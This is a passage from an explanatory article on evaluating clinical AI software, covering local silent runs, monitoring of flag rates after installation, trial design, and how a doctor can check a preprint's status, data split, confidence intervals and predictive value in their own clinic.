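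They could then compare settings before any clinician saw an output. Acting on 18 kinds of finding gave a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90%. Acting on 41 kinds raised sensitivity to 97% but lowered specificity to 63%. They chose 32 kinds, which gave a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 79%.

The registry group included only patients whose original X-ray report had already mentioned an abnormality. The 96% therefore applies only to cancers that a person had at least partly spotted, not to those that people overlook. The shortcut is useful for choosing a setting but provides poor evidence that the software finds more cancer.

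### Monitoring after installation

A program's answers can change with the scans even when its code stays the same. *Inconsistency of AI in Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a 2024 preprint, tested an FDA-approved program on a phantom, an artificial head containing three aneurysms. The researchers scanned it three times at each of 21 radiation doses, with two methods of turning the raw data into images. The aneurysms stayed the same, so any change in the program's answers had to come from the scans. A hospital could run a check like this after each scanner upgrade without involving patients.

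Monitoring detects a change in the flag rate far sooner than a rise in missed cancers. In Manchester, the chosen setting flagged 21.6% of X-rays, and the seven trusts together produced about 1,600 X-rays a week. At that volume, chance would move the weekly flag rate by about two percentage points either way, so a jump to 25% would stand out within a week. A fall in sensitivity from 96% to 90% would raise the number of missed cancers across all seven trusts from about 6 to about 14 in two months, but staff would learn of them only as the diagnoses came in over the following months. In a single trust of average size, the number would rise from about one to two, which nobody would notice.

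For this reason, a hospital should monitor the flag rate continuously and periodically link its results to a cancer registry. Abulibdeh and colleagues also suggest that hospitals keep a list of approved AI products, as they do for drugs, and track each one's performance over time. Monitoring should be closest in the first year after clearance, when recalls are concentrated. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists diagnostic or measurement errors as the most common cause of recalls.

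### Are trials too slow for software?

Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, acknowledge that a version of the software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. A registered randomised trial of aneurysm software, listed by Syfrah (2023), enrolled its first patient in May 2024 and expected the last visit for its main outcome, which is only accuracy, in July 2026. LungIMPACT used version 4.0 of its program throughout. A company could reasonably object to spending five years proving the value of software it no longer sells. If the software works, delay also deprives patients of its benefits.

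One way to make trials quicker and cheaper is to build them into ordinary care, as LungIMPACT did. It used records that the hospitals already kept, and it randomised days rather than patients, so staff did not have to seek each patient's consent. Notices in the departments told patients how to opt out, and one person did. The trial covered more than 93,000 X-rays in under 18 months. However, without individual consent, the researchers could not compare AI with no AI. No design can shorten the wait for outcomes such as interval cancers, which take two years to appear. The MASAI team eased this delay by publishing interim safety results in 2023, but LungIMPACT's hopeful interim report shows the risk of relying on such results for the final answer.

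Staged updates under the FDA's predetermined change control plans are another option. Abulibdeh and colleagues would add strict version numbering and predefined triggers for retesting. A sensible approach would be to repeat the external test and a silent run for every new version, and to repeat the trial only when the software's role changes, for instance from marking suspicious areas to deciding whose images get a second reader.

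Whether a trial of an old version still applies to a new one depends on why the trial came out as it did. LungIMPACT's result probably holds for other chest X-ray programs. The software had marked something on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer (about 90%), so a more accurate version could have changed the outcome little, and the wait for a CT would be the same. MASAI's result is less certain to carry over. The safety of its approach depends on the software sending few cancers to a single reader, and a new version that scored mammograms differently could unintentionally send more.

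The third answer emphasizes local testing and monitoring. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating each tool where people will use it. Silent runs are comparatively quick. They took about four months in Toronto and two in Manchester, and in both cases the hospitals learned something they needed to know.

Local tests can't fully replace trials, because they measure how well the software performs, not how it affects patients. The program in LungIMPACT would very likely have passed such tests. It marked most of the cancers, and reports came back sooner, but patients waited as long as before for a scan.

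## How can a reader judge a claim that has not been peer reviewed?

A doctor who hears about a new program usually has no trial like LungIMPACT to consult and no silent run from their own hospital. Often the only evidence is a preprint. The doctor can still check what has happened to it since it was posted, find out which patients the test images came from, and recalculate the results for their own clinic.

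In this invented example, a team at one hospital posts a preprint on medRxiv in October 2025. According to the abstract, a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with 95% sensitivity (190 of 200 cases) and 90% specificity (180 of 200 X-rays without pneumonia), and "could support diagnosis in primary care". A doctor reads the preprint in December 2026. At the doctor's clinic, 2% of the patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia.

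### What has happened to the paper since?

A reader can start with the preprint's DOI, a permanent link. On medRxiv it leads to the newest version or, if the authors have withdrawn the paper, to a statement of the reason. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that since August 2023 both servers have also put "Withdrawn:" at the start of a withdrawn paper's title, so that search engines and indexes pick up the warning. The servers don't investigate complaints themselves, so a paper without a notice hasn't necessarily been checked. Authors usually correct smaller mistakes by posting a revised version. The Info/History tab lists the earlier versions, and comparing the first with the latest shows whether the test set or the results have changed.

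Readers can next look for a journal version, which may contain corrections that the preprint lacks, because some journals ask authors not to post changes made in response to referees. medRxiv usually adds a link within about two weeks of journal publication. Evidence suggests that missing links are fairly common, although medRxiv describes them as rare. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that medRxiv's own records showed a journal version for 52.9% of its preprints. The share rose to 78.7% when they also matched titles and first authors against a large database. For arXiv it rose from 46.5% to 69.6%. The true gap may be smaller, because the higher figures leave out preprints posted after 2022, which have had less time to reach a journal, and the loose title matching may have matched some preprints to the wrong articles.

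*PreprintToPaper dataset* (Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr, 2025) describes a paper whose fourth version appeared on bioRxiv in August 2020. A journal published the paper six weeks later, but bioRxiv still listed it as a preprint only.

The doctor should therefore search Google Scholar for the title and then, since titles often change, for the first author and the name of the model. The "All versions" link under a result groups copies of the same paper. A similar title is not enough to identify a match. Badalova and colleagues had two people check 299 pairs that only just met their threshold for similar titles, and 28% were different papers. Comparing the author lists and the number of test cases will usually show whether it is the same paper.

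Two databases can help, though both have gaps:

- Europe PMC, a free database of life-science papers, has an Article Status Monitor. Anyone can paste in a DOI to look for newer versions, a journal article or a withdrawal. Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, warn that its automatic matching fails if the title or first author has changed. It covers only the COVID-19 preprints from arXiv, so it is little use for most computer science papers.
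- PubMed shows a journal version under the heading "Update in", according to Premji, McGill and Riegelman (2026), in *A comparison of preprint search aggregators*. But it includes only preprints with support from the US National Institutes of Health, or an author there, from four servers (National Library of Medicine's *NIH Preprint Pilot*). A preprint's absence from PubMed therefore means very little.

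If the team had used arXiv, the doctor would need to look in different places. The journal reference on an arXiv page appears only if the author adds it, according to the help page *Add Journal Reference*, so a blank field doesn't mean the paper is unpublished. If a paper has been accepted but not yet published, its authors note this in the Comments field. A withdrawal appears as a new version with the reason in the same field, and the older full text stays available under Submission History (*Withdrawing an article*). Someone who follows an old link straight to the PDF could miss the notice.

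A reader who finds a journal version should also check the journal's page, because preprints often don't mention that the journal version has been retracted. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, identified 30 preprints whose journal versions were later retracted. Only 11 of the preprints mentioned the retraction, and five were marked as withdrawn. Policies vary between servers. SSRN, which Elsevier owns, reserves the right to withdraw the preprint in such cases and remove its text (*SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*).

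For the invented preprint, the doctor finds one revised version, which corrects a typing error, and no journal article or withdrawal. The lack of a journal article after 14 months is weak evidence against the paper. Among the medRxiv preprints that Janda and colleagues followed, those that reached a journal took a median of six months, but most of the diagnostic preprints that Sommer and colleagues followed had not reached one within a year. The doctor can ask medRxiv to send an alert if the paper's status changes.

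### Which patients, which diagnosis, which split?

The answers aren't in the abstract, so the doctor turns to the methods section. In the invented paper, the pneumonia X-rays came from adults admitted to hospital, and the others came from people having a routine check before starting a job. The clinic sees neither group. Its patients with pneumonia are often less ill, which is likely to lower sensitivity, and many of its other patients have heart failure, old scars or bronchitis, which is likely to lower specificity. The people starting jobs were probably younger than the hospital patients, so the model may have learned to recognise age.

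The reference standard was the radiologists' written reports on the same X-rays, so the 95% measures agreement with radiologists, which is not quite the same as detecting pneumonia.

The researchers "randomly divided 2,000 X-rays" into 1,600 for development and 400 for testing. They don't mention patients, so X-rays from the same person may be in both sets, and this leakage may have inflated the results. The doctor can email the corresponding author or comment on medRxiv to ask whether the X-rays came from 2,000 different people. If they did, this leakage can't have occurred.

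### How much could be chance?

Even a perfectly designed test of 200 cases gives an imprecise result. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true values that fit the observed share. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

A reader can judge how precise a reported result is by calculating a confidence interval from the number of cases. If a model detects 190 of 200 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 91% to 97%. If it correctly classifies 180 of 200 X-rays without pneumonia, the interval for its specificity is about 85% to 93%.

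The formula assumes 200 independent cases. If the 200 pneumonia X-rays came from only 80 patients, and the model always gave the same answer for images of the same person, the real sample size would be 80 and the interval would widen to 88% to 98%.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for easy cases, doubtful labels or leakage. With 2,000 cases and the same sensitivity, it would narrow to 94–96%, but the result would be just as misleading if the cases were still too easy.

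### What would the results mean in the clinic?

Assuming for now that the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in the clinic as in the preprint, the doctor can recalculate its positive predictive value using the disease's prevalence in the clinic.

| | Preprint's test set | 10,000 clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 200 | 200 |
| True alarms | 190 | 190 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 10 |
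| Without pneumonia | 200 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 20 | 980 |
| Share of flagged patients with pneumonia | 90% | 16% |

In the clinic, only about one flagged patient in six would have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do next. A second look at the X-ray takes a few minutes, but if doctors prescribed antibiotics to everyone the software flagged, 980 people would take them unnecessarily.

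Chance alone could put the 16% anywhere from about 11%, calculated from the lower limits of both intervals, to about 23%, calculated from the upper limits. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about specificity, although the abstract puts sensitivity first.

Bias could cause more errors. If specificity fell to 70%, as it did for the neck-fracture software on older patients, the model would raise 2,940 false alarms and only 6% of flagged patients would have pneumonia. If the model found only 60% of the milder cases that the clinic sees, it would miss about 80 of the 200 patients with pneumonia instead of 10.

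### What the study allows the authors to claim

In the invented study, the model agreed with radiologists on most of 400 selected X-rays from one hospital, and it may have been trained on images from some of the same patients. This result is a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't support using it in primary care.

An external test on every adult who has a chest X-ray at several other clinics could show whether the model is as accurate there. If 2% of those patients had pneumonia, the team would need to test about 10,000 to find 200 with the disease.

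Only a prospective study could show whether doctors still take the alarms seriously when five out of six are false, and whether patients get treatment sooner.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| The model can separate these X-rays | Test images from patients who played no part in development | "Detects pneumonia accurately" |
| It works at other hospitals | The unchanged model and threshold, tested on representative patients from independent hospitals | "Generalises well", after cross-validation or a test on another public collection |
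| It matches doctors | Doctors and model tested on the same representative cases, with an independent reference standard | "Outperforms radiologists", after a comparison with a few readers on selected images |
| It helps doctors | A study of their decisions with and without it | "Supports clinical decisions", based on the model's accuracy alone |
| It works in routine practice | Results on new patients as they arrive | "Real-world performance", measured on stored scans |
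| It benefits patients | A controlled trial, preferably randomised, that measures outcomes important to them | "Improves care", because reports came back faster |

### The same paper in a journal, and a trial in a preprint

If a journal published the invented paper unchanged, the doctor's calculations would stay the same, because the patients, the labels and the vague description of the split would be the same. Acceptance would show that an editor and probably two or three referees found no fault serious enough to reject the paper, which justifies a little extra confidence. But the doctor still wouldn't know the most important fact about the data, which is whether the team split the X-rays by patient. If the journal version stated that they had, the doctor could stop worrying about that form of leakage, but a revised preprint could supply the same information just as well.

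Another hypothetical preprint reports a registered trial at ten clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 20,000 patients to care with or without the software. A panel that didn't know which group each patient was in identified 200 patients with pneumonia in each group. Doctors started treatment on the same day for 150 of the 200 in the software group and 120 in the other. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24.

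Before relying on this result, the doctor should look up the trial's registration number, which medRxiv requires for any study that assigns people to an intervention. The first preprint needs no number because it only tested a model on stored images. A number doesn't prove that the researchers planned the analysis in advance, since medRxiv accepts trials that were registered late. The doctor should check in the registry entry that the trial was registered before it started, and that the main outcome and planned number of patients match the paper. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so the doctor can see whether the researchers changed the outcome partway through. If a paper gives no number, searching the registry for the software's name may still turn up the trial, or another whose results have not yet been reported.

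If the entry matches the paper, the trial preprint gives the doctor much better grounds for using its software than the journal article gives for the first model. It still needs review, because referees might find that the researchers left out patients who dropped out or failed to allow for differences between clinics. The result also concerns the speed of treatment, so it doesn't show that fewer patients died or went to hospital. While it waits for the journal version, a clinic could reasonably start a silent run to check whether the software flags about as many of its patients as expected from the trial.
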